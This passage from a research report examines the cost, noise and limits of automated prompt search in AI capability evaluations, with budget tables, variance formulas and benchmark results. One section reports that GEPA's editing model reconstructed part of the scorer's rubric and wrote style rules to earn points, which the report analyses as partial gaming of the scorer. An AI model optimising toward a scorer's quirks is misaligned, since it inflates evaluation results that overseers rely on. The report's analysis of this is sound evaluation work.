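Terminal-Bench produces long records of commands and errors, so careful reading can help more there. In one run, the agent added three changes to a good prompt, and the validation score fell by 3 points. It worked out which change caused the drop, went back to the earlier version and added one sentence about file formatting. That prompt had the highest validation score of the run. GEPA can also return to an earlier prompt, but it does so by a random draw.

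The agent's notes also fit the finding that feedback mostly yields general advice. On AIME, the agent added mathematical tips to the prompt, and training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7% while validation accuracy fell slightly below the starting prompt's. It noted that such additions don't generalise and spent the rest of the run simplifying the prompt. On HotpotQA, it sorted 126 failures and found that 57 involved wordy answers, such as a full sentence where the expected answer was "no". Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible produced much of the gain.

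The notes seem important. Without memory, the agent's score fell to 49.3 on AIME, slightly below GEPA's, and to 48 on Terminal-Bench. Removing Python lowered the scores less, to 51.3 on AIME and 51.1 on Terminal-Bench.

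## What the search costs in queries

Papers on prompt search report their budgets in different units. Sun and colleagues count API calls, but each call in black-box tuning scores one prompt on the whole training set. With 16 examples in each of two classes, 8,000 calls amount to 256,000 rollouts. Singhal and colleagues count the 12,800 prompts that their writer produced in training. RLPE scored each prompt on ten questions, which makes about 128,000 rollouts if the target model answered each question once. Agrawal and colleagues count rollouts directly, as do Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, which introduces BudgetAPO, a prompt optimiser for very small budgets.

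These are the budgets for one search on one task:

| Search | Budget as published | Items per prompt | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt, two classes | 192,000 prompts | up to 32 | up to 6.1 million |
| Black-box tuning, 14 classes | 20,000 calls | 224 | 4.5 million |
| Black-box tuning, two classes | 8,000 calls | 32 | 256,000 |
| RLPE | 12,800 prompts | 10 | about 128,000 |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts | varies | 1,839 to 7,051 |
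| MIPROv2 | 2,270 to 6,926 rollouts | varies | 2,270 to 6,926 |
| BudgetAPO | 250 calls | 10 to 30 | up to 250 |

Rollouts also differ in how much computation they need. With RoBERTa-large, a rollout is a single pass over a short text, and black-box tuning on film reviews took about ten minutes on one graphics card. On HotpotQA, a GEPA rollout runs a whole question-answering system, which calls the model five times according to *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 6,871 rollouts take about 34,000 model calls.

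### Training, validation and repeated costs

Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training items to reach its best results. In the runs by Oved and colleagues, one in every three to five rewrites passed GEPA's three-item filter. Each attempt takes six rollouts, three for the parent prompt and three for the rewrite. If one attempt in four passes and there are 300 selection items, GEPA uses 24 rollouts to find a new prompt and 300 to validate it, so validation accounts for 93% of the total.

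The table leaves out the rollouts RLPE uses to filter questions before training. Singhal and colleagues ran every candidate question 10 to 12 times and discarded those that better prompts didn't help with. This removed up to half the questions on some benchmarks, so keeping 1,000 could take another 24,000 rollouts.

An evaluator pays these costs once per search, but has to search again when a new model comes out. A long prompt also costs more with every use. Oved and colleagues compared two prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA. One cost $35 less to find but used 840 more input tokens per question, which cancelled the saving after about 50,000 questions. On a mathematics benchmark, the prompt that was cheaper to find led the model to write longer answers, which cancelled the saving after 4,400 questions.

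### Why searching vectors takes so many queries

The standard result for zeroth-order methods, which estimate the gradient from a small step in a random direction, shows how the cost grows with the number of dimensions. The estimate is right on average. But in $d$ dimensions its average squared length is $d+2$ times that of the true gradient, and nearly all the excess is noise. To avoid overshooting, the search has to take steps that are $d+2$ times shorter. If $L$ is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, one step of the best size is guaranteed to reduce the loss by at least

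$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}{2L}\ \text{ with the true gradient,}\qquad \frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}{2L\,(d+2)}\ \text{ on average with the estimate.}$$

The search therefore needs about $d$ times as many steps, and each step takes two evaluations. For a fifty-token prompt of 51,200 numbers, the factor is 51,202. Black-box tuning's projection to 500 numbers reduces it to 502. Evolution strategies use only rankings, but on simple smooth functions the number of evaluations they need also grows in proportion to the dimension.

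These figures are worst cases. If the loss curves along only $r$ directions and is linear along all the others, the effective dimension $r$ replaces $d$ in the formula. Optimising a long prompt can then take almost as few queries as optimising a short one.

Searches over written instructions avoid this problem because a language model proposes sensible rewrites, often based on the target model's mistakes, instead of trying directions at random. That is the main reason GEPA needs only thousands of rollouts, while black-box tuning uses hundreds of thousands. Testing whether a rewrite is any better still takes many queries.

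### Why noise makes comparisons expensive

Suppose one prompt gets 70% of items right and another gets 75%. An evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. These are conventional error rates, and they correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent rollouts needed for each prompt is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}250,$$

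or 2,500 for the pair. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, larger differences are much cheaper to detect. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290 rollouts per prompt.

Testing both prompts on the same items reduces the number, because neither can then benefit from an easier set. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the difference on one item as

$$v = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_p^2 - 2\gamma,$$

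where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the variances of the two prompts' scores and $\gamma$ is their covariance. The covariance is high if the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same items. For right-or-wrong scores, what matters is how often the prompts disagree:

| Items on which the 70% and 75% prompts disagree | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 40% (successes unrelated) | 1,250 |
| 20% | 620 |
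| 10% | 310 |
| 5% (the better prompt never loses an item) | 150 |

Each item still takes two rollouts. Pairing also helps less when the model's answers vary randomly between runs, since even two runs of the same prompt will then disagree on some items.

Most prompt optimisers compare candidates on far fewer items than this. Suppose a search tests the current prompt and a rewrite on 20 items, and accepts the rewrite only if it scores higher. If one prompt is right and the other wrong on a fifth of items, the search will reject a rewrite that is truly 5 percentage points better about 40% of the time, and accept one that is 5 points worse about 23% of the time. A search on this scale can reliably find only large improvements.

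### Fitting the test to the noise

BudgetAPO first scores the starting prompt on 16 items to estimate $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores. It then sets the number of items for all later comparisons to

$$s = \left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2,$$

with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. The aim is a standard error of about 10 points for each prompt's average. More items leave fewer attempts. With 250 calls and two rewrites per round, 10 items allow 11 rounds and 25 items allow only 4.

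Liu and colleagues tested BudgetAPO on seven benchmarks with five open models, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." With a budget of 250 calls, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt, 59.9% for GEPA and 61.5% for the best rival. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, largely because of its settings. On five of the seven benchmarks, its first validation pass takes 300 calls, more than the whole budget. A smaller selection set would probably have helped. With one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, GEPA needed 500 calls to match what BudgetAPO reached with 100.

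It is less clear whether adapting to the noise helped. On Gemma-4-31B, fixing the number of items at 20 lowered the average from 71.6% to 69.8%, but about two thirds of that drop came from HotpotQA. BudgetAPO used only 10 items there, so its advantage probably came from making more attempts rather than measuring them better. On SuperGPQA, a noisy benchmark of graduate-level questions, fixing the number at 20 worked slightly better.

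### Dropping weak candidates early

Splitting the budget evenly across prompts wastes rollouts on those that are clearly bad. Choosing a prompt resembles best-arm identification, a "multi-armed bandit" problem in which a player has a fixed number of pulls to find the slot machine with the highest average payout. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang et al., 2024) introduced TRIPLE, a framework that treats each prompt as a machine and each rollout as a pull.

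One of its methods, sequential halving, divides the budget into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the prompts after each. With 30 prompts and 150 rollouts, there are five rounds of 30. Every prompt gets one rollout in the first round, the surviving 15 get two each in the second, and the last two get 15 each in the fifth. By the end, the two finalists have had nearly 30 rollouts each, while an even split would have given every prompt five.

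Shi and colleagues used 12 tasks that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models. On both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, sequential halving chose prompts that were 15% more accurate, in relative terms, than those chosen by splitting the budget evenly. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 10 rollouts per prompt, a variant that can drop a prompt after any rollout led by about 10%, and with 30 per prompt all the methods did about equally well.

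A good prompt can be eliminated early through bad luck. A prompt with 75% accuracy fails its only first-round item a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by sharing information between similar prompts. One version of their method trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its wording, and it works even with 150 prompts and only 100 rollouts.

Newer optimisers give each candidate a larger first test. *HERO* (2026), a method for program generation, first scores four candidates on the same 50 items out of 250. It can then assign two more batches of 50, so the candidates use at most 300 rollouts per round, compared with 1,000 if each ran on all 250 items. For the final choice among saved prompts, HERO allows a larger share, 75% of the rollouts in a full evaluation. *Explore More, Validate Less* instead builds a pool of candidates first and then fully validates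 only some of them, chosen at random or by a small neural network.

### Choosing informative items

An item that every prompt gets right can't help to rank them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Select Smarter, Not More*, choose items as an adaptive school test does, by matching them to the ability of the candidates. Their method, POES, gives each prompt $p$ an ability $\theta_p$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and models the chance of a right answer as

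$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-b_i)}}.$$

Suppose the two best prompts have abilities 1.0 and 0.5. Their chances of answering an item of difficulty 0.75 correctly are 56% and 44%. On an easy item of difficulty −3, the chances are 98% and 97%, so the item hardly separates the prompts. POES favours items like the first. It also rewards variety, because otherwise it might choose only questions about dates. It replaces at most five items per round to keep scores comparable.

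Ma and colleagues report that 20 items chosen this way matched or beat 30 to 50 items chosen naively, with 35% to 60% fewer tokens. Selecting the items added about 4% to the token count. With only 10 items, accuracy in one comparison fell from 82.0% to 80.4%, slightly below that of the rival methods, with 34% fewer tokens.

The gains vary a lot between models. On the MATH benchmark, POES beat the next-best selection method by 12.5 points with Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.2 with Qwen-2.5-7B, both of which are small, older models. The items POES chooses are deliberately unrepresentative, so a prompt's score on them does not estimate its accuracy on the task. An evaluator still needs more queries for a final test on randomly drawn items.

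### Searching on a cheaper model

Most of the cost of a GEPA search is the target model answering questions. Oved and colleagues write the total as

$$C \approx (K N_{\text{val}} + 2Ab)\,c_{\text{answer}} + A\,c_{\text{edit}},$$

where $A$ is the number of attempted rewrites, $b$ the number of items in the first filter, $K$ the number of rewrites that pass it, and $N_{\text{val}}$ the number of selection items. The two $c$'s are the prices of one answer and one edit. The first term usually dominates, so they let a cheap model answer during the search, kept a strong model for the edits, and then gave the finished prompt to a stronger target.

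Across four tasks and eleven models, the cheap search did as well as or better than a search run entirely on the target model in 36 of 48 comparisons. It cost 5.6 to 14 times less on Claude and GPT models and 25 to 54 times less on Gemini models, which write long chains of reasoning for every answer. Its worst results scored about 6% below the full search.

This comparison flatters the cheap search, because it often had a stronger editing model than the full one. Oved and colleagues separated the two effects on IFBench, the test of obeying constraints, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the final target:

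| Model answering during the search | Editing model | Score on Haiku | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | $1.95 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Sonnet 5 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | 56.0 | $28.52 |

With Sonnet 5 editing in both cases, the cheaper answering model cut the cost by a factor of nine and lost only 1.4 points. With the weaker editor it lost 7.6 points, so the saving depends on a good editing model.

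The method fails if the cheap model can't do the task at all, because every prompt then scores close to zero and the search can't identify the better ones. This is a serious limitation for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who often want to test skills that only the strongest models might have. Optimisation also adds little on some tasks. On LiveBench-Math, the starting prompt scored within 1 to 4 points of every optimised one.

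### The price of one search

Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA searches for six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. If the budgets were the same as for Qwen3-8B, that is about 0.4 cents per rollout. Reasoning models cost much more. Oved and colleagues saved $457 on HotpotQA by not running the search on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a full search on that model must cost more than $457, or at least 6.6 cents per rollout.

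The most expensive model in Oved and colleagues' price list is gpt-5.5, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table below uses those prices with assumed token counts, and leaves out the cost of the editing model. In agent tasks, the model rereads a growing record at every step, so the estimates price all input at a tenth of the normal rate, the discount that Oved and colleagues assume for repeated text. The strongest models of late 2026 may cost more, which would raise the totals in proportion.

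| Type of rollout | Tokens in / out | One rollout | 250 rollouts | 5,000 rollouts | 128,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,500 / 500 | $0.01 | $3 | $56 | $1,400 |
| Short answer after reasoning | 1,500 / 5,000 | $0.08 | $20 | $390 | $10,000 |
| Agent task, 50 steps | 2 million / 50,000 | $1.25 | $310 | $6,250 | $160,000 |
| Agent task, 1,000 steps | 100 million / 1 million | $40 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $5.1 million |

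Price is hardly an obstacle for short answers. Even with reasoning, a GEPA-sized search costs a few hundred dollars, and reinforcement learning on the scale of RLPE costs about $10,000. For 50-step agent tasks, a company or government institute that cares about one particular result can afford a GEPA-sized search, but probably not for every task and every new model.

For the longest tasks, only searches of a few hundred rollouts are realistic, and at that size noise becomes the main problem. On Terminal-Bench, an optimising agent raised GPT-5's score from 35.6% to 53.3%. Confirming a difference that large takes about 120 independent rollouts per prompt, or 240 in all. At $40 each, these would cost $9,600, leaving almost nothing from a $10,000 budget for finding the better prompt.

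## Why some tasks respond to a better prompt and others do not

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 31 points on HotpotQA but by only 6 on LiveBench-Math. The model and the search method were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks. A search can succeed only if some candidate prompts are better than others and random variation in the model's answers doesn't hide this.

### Signal and noise

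Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, put both conditions into one formula. Suppose a search tries $N$ prompts on a single question and draws $M$ responses with each. Prompt $n$ produces a right answer with probability $p_n$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. The search sees only the share of right answers among the $M$ responses. On average, the variance of those shares across prompts is

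$$\text{noise}+\text{signal},\qquad \text{noise}=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n}p_n(1-p_n),\qquad \text{signal}=\frac1N\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2.$$

The noise comes from randomness among responses and shrinks as the search samples more of them. The signal is the task's prompt sensitivity, which is how much the true success rate depends on the prompt, and sampling more responses doesn't change it.

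Take two prompts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Each lies 0.05 from the average, so the signal is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The noise is

$$\Big(1-\frac12\Big)\frac{0.25+0.24}{2M}=\frac{0.1225}{M}.$$

With two responses per prompt, the noise is 0.06125, about 25 times the signal. The better prompt scores higher only 39% of the time, ties 37% and scores lower 24%. With 49 responses per prompt, the noise equals the signal, and the better prompt scores higher about 84% of the time.

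Gao and colleagues compared two tasks using Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, as both prompt writer and target model. They trained the writer with GRPO, 16 prompts at a time. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints, training on 64 questions raised accuracy on the separate test set from 35.0% to 39.5%. On AIME, training on the 30 problems from 2024 left accuracy on the 2025 problems at about 47%. GEPA reached 39.1% on IFBench and also brought no gain on AIME.

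To find out why, Gao and colleagues drew 16 prompts from the untrained writer and had the target model answer each training question 128 times under each prompt. The differences among prompts were much larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. They then trained on ten AIME questions one at a time. The more a question's success rate varied with the prompt, the more its training score rose.

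### Why more questions can weaken the signal

Some single AIME questions could thus be improved, although the full set of 30 could not. The reason is that a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Prompt B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The signal is large on either question alone, at 0.04, but zero on the two together. If prompt A had been better on both questions, the signal would have stayed at 0.04 and the noise would have halved, because the search would have twice as many responses to average.

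With a fixed number of responses per question, Gao and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio fell on AIME as they added questions but stayed constant on IFBench. They conclude that IFBench is homogeneous, meaning that the same prompts help on most of its questions. That seems too strong. If the same prompts helped on every question, the ratio would grow in proportion to the number of questions. The formula gives a constant ratio when a prompt's effect on one question is unrelated to its effect on the others. IFBench is homogeneous only compared with AIME, and it probably responds to search largely because prompts matter so much on each question.

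Question-by-question results from another optimiser are consistent with this. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted which test items an optimised prompt fixed and which it broke. With GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench, the new prompt fixed 12 of 42 items and broke 2. On AIME it fixed 3 of 30 and broke 4. With GPT-4o mini on a legal task about hearsay evidence, it fixed 8 of 49 and broke 9, so accuracy hardly changed even though 17 answers did. Each figure comes from one run, so some of these answers might also have changed on a rerun of the old prompt.

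If different questions need different prompts, an alternative is to write a prompt for each question, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Knowing How to Edit*. They train a small model to predict from the text alone whether a prompt will work on a given question, and it is right 83.7% of the time. If the model predicts a low chance of success, the prompt is rewritten.

### Training on two questions

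Gao and colleagues instead reduce the training set. Their method, p1, estimates the variance among prompts for every small subset of questions, subtracts the noise, and trains only on the subset with the most left. The default size is two. These are accuracies on later AIME problems, averaged over 64 answers per question:

| Training questions from AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
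| No optimisation | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| GEPA, 15 for training and 15 for validation | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| Four selected | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| Two selected, best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 |
| Two selected, other pair | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| One selected, better of two | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| One selected, worse of two | 45.0 | 51.3 |

The best pair of questions raised accuracy by 7 points on AIME 2025 and 8 on AIME 2026, and the resulting prompt also helped a larger Qwen model. The gain depends heavily on the choice of questions and on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair gained only 1.3 points on AIME 2025, which is within the noise. On IFBench, where the full set already gave a usable signal, smaller subsets did worse. Training on 16 questions gave 37.4%, and training on one gave 35.4%, about the same as no optimisation.

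The two questions may have helped because they gave the prompt writer a clear enough signal to move away from its starting prompts, as Gao and colleagues suggest, though two questions can't show which prompt is best for AIME as a whole. The winning prompt tells the model to think aloud in plain text and write down every idea, doubt and dead end, so much of the gain may come from longer working. GEPA's prompt, by contrast, contained a page of geometry hints that fitted particular training problems.

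Prompt search can raise AIME scores in some settings. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports that GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 from 47.3% to 59.3%. These percentages match 71 and 89 correct answers out of 150. Prompt sensitivity therefore depends on the task, the model and the candidate prompts together, and the 4B model's results don't establish that AIME is insensitive to prompts in general.

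### Errors that a prompt can and cannot fix

The variance formula measures sensitivity but doesn't explain it. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, look for the explanation in the model's errors, which they sort into three kinds of headroom:

- **Knowledge.** The model lacks a fact or skill.
- **Physical limits.** The output limit cuts the answer off.
- **Protocol.** The model could do the task but misreads the instructions or returns the answer in the wrong format.

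They argue that prompt search can fix only protocol errors. The other two kinds of error are not headroom in the stricter sense, which covers only errors that a better prompt could remove.

Yang and Li tested this mainly on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. Two of their search methods are structured, choosing among preset options for each part of a prompt, such as the role, examples and output format. The other two, GEPA and ESPO, rewrite the text freely, but ESPO adopts a rewrite only if it passes a statistical check.

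Structured search from the plain starting prompt barely changed average scores on three business tasks. The average went from 0.667 to 0.666 on financial analysis and stayed at 0.977 on contracts and 0.844 on mathematics. GEPA gained 0.002 on financial analysis. When search started instead from a prompt adjusted by rules about the model's supposed weaknesses, the average on financial analysis fell to 0.31, because several runs dropped to about 0.13.

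They then tested the two kinds of error they expected search not to fix. With replies capped at 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of six approaches recovered it. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA accepted no new prompt in 28 attempts. On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains very hard expert questions, each of six approaches got 2 or 3 of 30 test questions right. A further round with 100 questions also found no significant difference.

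The label "knowledge" is an inference. A failed search doesn't show that the model lacked the facts, since the search may have missed the right prompt. Supplying the missing facts and checking whether the errors disappear would test this more directly. The claim about output limits is also too broad, because one useful piece of advice in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues was to keep answers short enough to fit within the limit.

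### How small were the searches?

Unless they state otherwise, Yang and Li used 5 questions to develop prompts, 8 to choose among them and 20 to test them, with a search budget of 8. They count the rollouts each method uses, and even BudgetAPO used up to 250. If answers were simply right or wrong, a prompt with 80% accuracy would outscore one with 70% accuracy on eight validation questions only 57% of the time.

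The GPQA-Diamond test was larger, but it used 190 of the set's 198 questions, which left only eight for searching. On HLE, a prompt that doubled accuracy from 10% to 20% would on average get 6 of 30 questions right instead of 3, a difference that chance could easily hide. The results are good evidence that small searches don't help qwen3.8-flash on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that no better prompt exists.

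Chen's experiments show how a small budget can miss a real gain. The method is deliberately simple. A language model sees a few random examples and proposes a prompt, and the program keeps whichever proposal scores best on validation questions. These are its scores on HoVer, the document-finding task:

| Target model | Start | 620 rollouts | 7,068 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 44.0 | 56.7 |
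| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.3 | 45.7 | 54.7 |

For both models, more than half of the gain appeared only with the larger budget. But on LiveBench-Math, raising the budget from 620 to 1,860 rollouts improved validation scores while lowering test scores. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with only 30 training items, well-designed fixed prompts beat all the optimisers it tested that learn from written reflection. An evaluator with very little data may do better to write several careful prompts by hand.

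### The exception on gpt-6

Yang and Li did find one large gain on a strong model. On the financial task, GEPA improved gpt-6 by a reported 0.14, while ESPO adopted no new prompt and scored the same as the starting prompt. The raw scores don't all agree with the reported gain:

| Prompt for gpt-6 | Score | Gain over start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.704 | |
| GEPA's prompt, first reported score | 0.891 | 0.188 |
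| GEPA's prompt, second reported score | 0.844 | 0.140 |
| The same without its style rules | 0.809 | 0.105 |

The gain is large with either score, but the figure of 0.14 matches only the second, which Yang and Li use for comparison when they remove part of the prompt. Either the first score is an error or GEPA's prompt scored quite differently in two evaluations.

Part of GEPA's reported gain came from learning how the scorer awarded points. Its editing model received feedback on each part of the score and used it to reconstruct some of the scorer's rubric. The model wrote a section of style rules that required one of two summary templates and certain named figures, with a warning that violations would fail. Removing this section lowered the score by 0.035, a quarter of the reported gain. Yang and Li attribute the remaining 0.105 to clearer task instructions, such as the order of the financial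 calculations.

That split is uncertain. If both scores for GEPA's prompt are correct, they differ by 0.047, which is more than the part attributed to the rubric. The 0.035 may also not all be gaming. A user might reasonably want a required summary format, and the starting prompt may just have omitted it.

### When the model changes during the test

Yang and Li reached gpt-6 through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models run by different companies. During outages, the gateway silently sent requests to another model. They discovered this by recording the model name in every response and excluded the five affected results. When they repeated some experiments, an automatic check caught three more switches. They also found that a model sold as an independent frontier system was qwen3.8-flash under another name.

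A larger problem was that one prompt, with its wording unchanged, scored 87.3% on GPQA-Diamond and then 65.0% about 48 hours later. Later checks reproduced the original behaviour. Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change on the provider's side, which would explain why nearly all the changed answers went from right to wrong.

The 22-point drop is larger than any gain they report from search. An evaluator who tested the new prompt two days after the old one could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the prompt. Checking the model's name guards against substitution, but not against a change to a model that keeps its name. Alternating the two prompts within the same session guards against both problems.

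### Six optimisers and eight models on chess

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran much larger searches on a task with plenty of room for improvement. They used half of a set of 1,118 Lichess chess puzzles for the search and the other half for testing. The target model receives a position and the list of legal moves, and must return one move. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the reference solution.

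The six optimisers included GEPA, which used about 3,400 scored attempts per run, and MIPROv2. Two others, BootstrapFewShot and a random-search version of it, only add solved puzzles to the prompt. COPRO only rewrites the instruction, and SIMBA can add both rules and solved puzzles. Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash for optimisers that needed a separate model to write prompts. For each model, the table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with the best of the six optimisers, averaged over three runs.

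| Target model | Output tokens per move | Start | Best optimiser | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 5.8 | 5.9 | no |
| Jev 1.13 | none | 7.3 | 9.3 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5 | 10.4 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6 | 12.3 | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5 | 16.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3 | 33.9 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7 | 31.7 | no |
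| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9 | 32.7 | no |

(Jev picks a move from the list instead of writing text. Luna's best result is its starting prompt, which two of the optimisers returned unchanged.)

Four models improved. Lesort and colleagues tested each combination of model and optimiser separately at the 5% level, so about two of the 47 combinations would look significant by chance. They found 14 significant combinations, so most of the gains are probably real. However, choosing the best of six optimisers by test score makes the gains in the table look slightly larger than they are.

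Optimisation also changed the ranking. Flash Lite started more than 5 points behind Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. With the starting prompts, it cost about a tenth as much per move as they did. Its lead over Luna is fairly clear, but its 1.1-point lead over the optimised Muse Spark is within the variation between runs. A comparison using a single shared prompt would have ranked Flash Lite third of the eight, below two models that it can match or beat.

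All four optimisers that reliably put solved puzzles into Flash Lite's prompt raised its score by at least 6 points. COPRO raised it by 2.8 points and GEPA by 0.7. At the start, about 5% of Flash Lite's replies were illegal or unreadable moves, so better formatting probably explains only a small part of the improvement. On Luna, however, adding solved puzzles with BootstrapFewShot lowered the score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

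Luna and Muse Spark, the two models that wrote long outputs before choosing a move, did not clearly gain. That fits the idea that good prompts mostly add something reasoning models already do. But GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very short replies and didn't gain either. Muse Spark also fits the headroom account poorly. It had the highest rate of illegal or unreadable moves, at 9%, which looks like a protocol problem, yet no optimiser improved it significantly.

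The improved prompts were often specific to one model. Of 49 transfers to a different model, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. The prompt optimised for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Solving more puzzles also did not clearly make the models play better. In short games against the chess program Stockfish, the optimised prompts did not significantly reduce the average size of the models' mistakes.

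### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied single revisions rather than finished prompts. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches, covering five models and 11 datasets, and recorded how accuracy changed with each revision. They had GPT-4o rate the prompts on features such as clarity and irrelevant detail, and searched the inserted text for common phrases. They weighted the revisions so that those with a given feature and those without it started from similar prompts.

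Four associations survived correction for the number of comparisons:

| Edit | Type of task | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Step-by-step manipulation, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step manipulation | +6.2 |
| Adding orders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 |
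| Asking for a brief or simple answer | Logic puzzles | −8.3 |

The logic result is plausible because a model told to be brief may skip the intermediate steps it needs. On the step-by-step tasks, longer prompts tended to work better, so the harm there seems to come from irrelevant material rather than length.

These correlations may not be causal, because optimisers usually make several edits at once and tend to add orders when a prompt is already failing. The result for arithmetic also comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted drop was 27.7 points over 64 revisions, compared with 1.9 points over 14 on GSM8K. The models started at about 97% on both datasets, so the large fall on MultiArith may mean that some revisions broke the answer format rather than the arithmetic. Gong and Wen also say in one place that the step-by-step group contains two datasets and in another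 that it contains one.

The share of questions a model got wrong at the start hardly predicted how much a revised prompt would help, with a correlation of 0.05. A low starting score is therefore not enough reason to search for a better prompt, since the errors may not be ones that a prompt can fix.

### Do strong reasoning models still gain?

On one reading of the evidence, strong reasoning models gain little from better prompts because they already work through problems step by step and follow instructions well, the habits that optimised prompts most often teach. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2% across several models and benchmarks. Two prompt optimisers added only 0.1 points beyond that.

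*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts that combine up to 20 instructions. Rewriting the combined prompt raised weaker models' rate of following the instructions by up to 11 percentage points, but made almost no difference for stronger models. The null results on qwen3.8-flash and the chess results for Luna and Muse Spark are consistent with this pattern.

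The other reading is that researchers have often looked for gains with searches that were too small or too restricted, on tasks where the models already score highly. GEPA, which rewrites prompts freely, produced a gain on gpt-6 where ESPO produced none. An optimising agent raised GPT-5's score on Terminal-Bench by about half. *PromptFlow* (2025) found that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, gained more from optimisation than the non-reasoning Qwen-max, on classification and on finding names in text. That comparison involves only two models, which differ in many other ways.

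The two readings mostly concern different tasks. The case for small gains is strongest for exam questions, which state the problem fully and only require the model to reason. The larger gains come from tasks with unstated conventions or many steps, where a model can fail by searching for the wrong document or presenting its result in the wrong form. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* found this contrast with a single method. Training a prompt writer improved the retrieval of supporting documents on HoVer by 7.3 points and answers on HotpotQA by 11.0, but helped little on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Prompt search is therefore more likely to help a strong model on agent tasks than on exam questions, although agent tasks are also the most expensive to search.

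An evaluator can check how sensitive a task is to prompts before running a full search. Testing ten varied prompts on 100 items, with two responses per item, takes 2,000 rollouts. If accuracy is around 60%, randomness in the responses gives each prompt's average a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points. If the observed averages have a standard deviation of 6 points, prompts probably do matter. If the averages differ no more than this randomness would produce, a search that starts from similar prompts will have little real variation to select from.

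A flat result in such a pilot doesn't prove that better prompts can't improve the model's performance. The first 16 prompts that Gao and colleagues tried on AIME scored about the same, yet training on two questions produced a prompt that scored 7 points higher.

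## The optimised score as a lower bound on capability

A prompt that brings out a high score gives an evaluator definite information about the model. A search that finds no such prompt gives much less. The argument for treating the two results differently has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With some prompt, the model scores $s$ on the task.
2. The scorer gives points only for doing the task.
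3. The ability that earned those points lies in the model and not in the prompt.
4. Therefore the model can do the task at level $s$.

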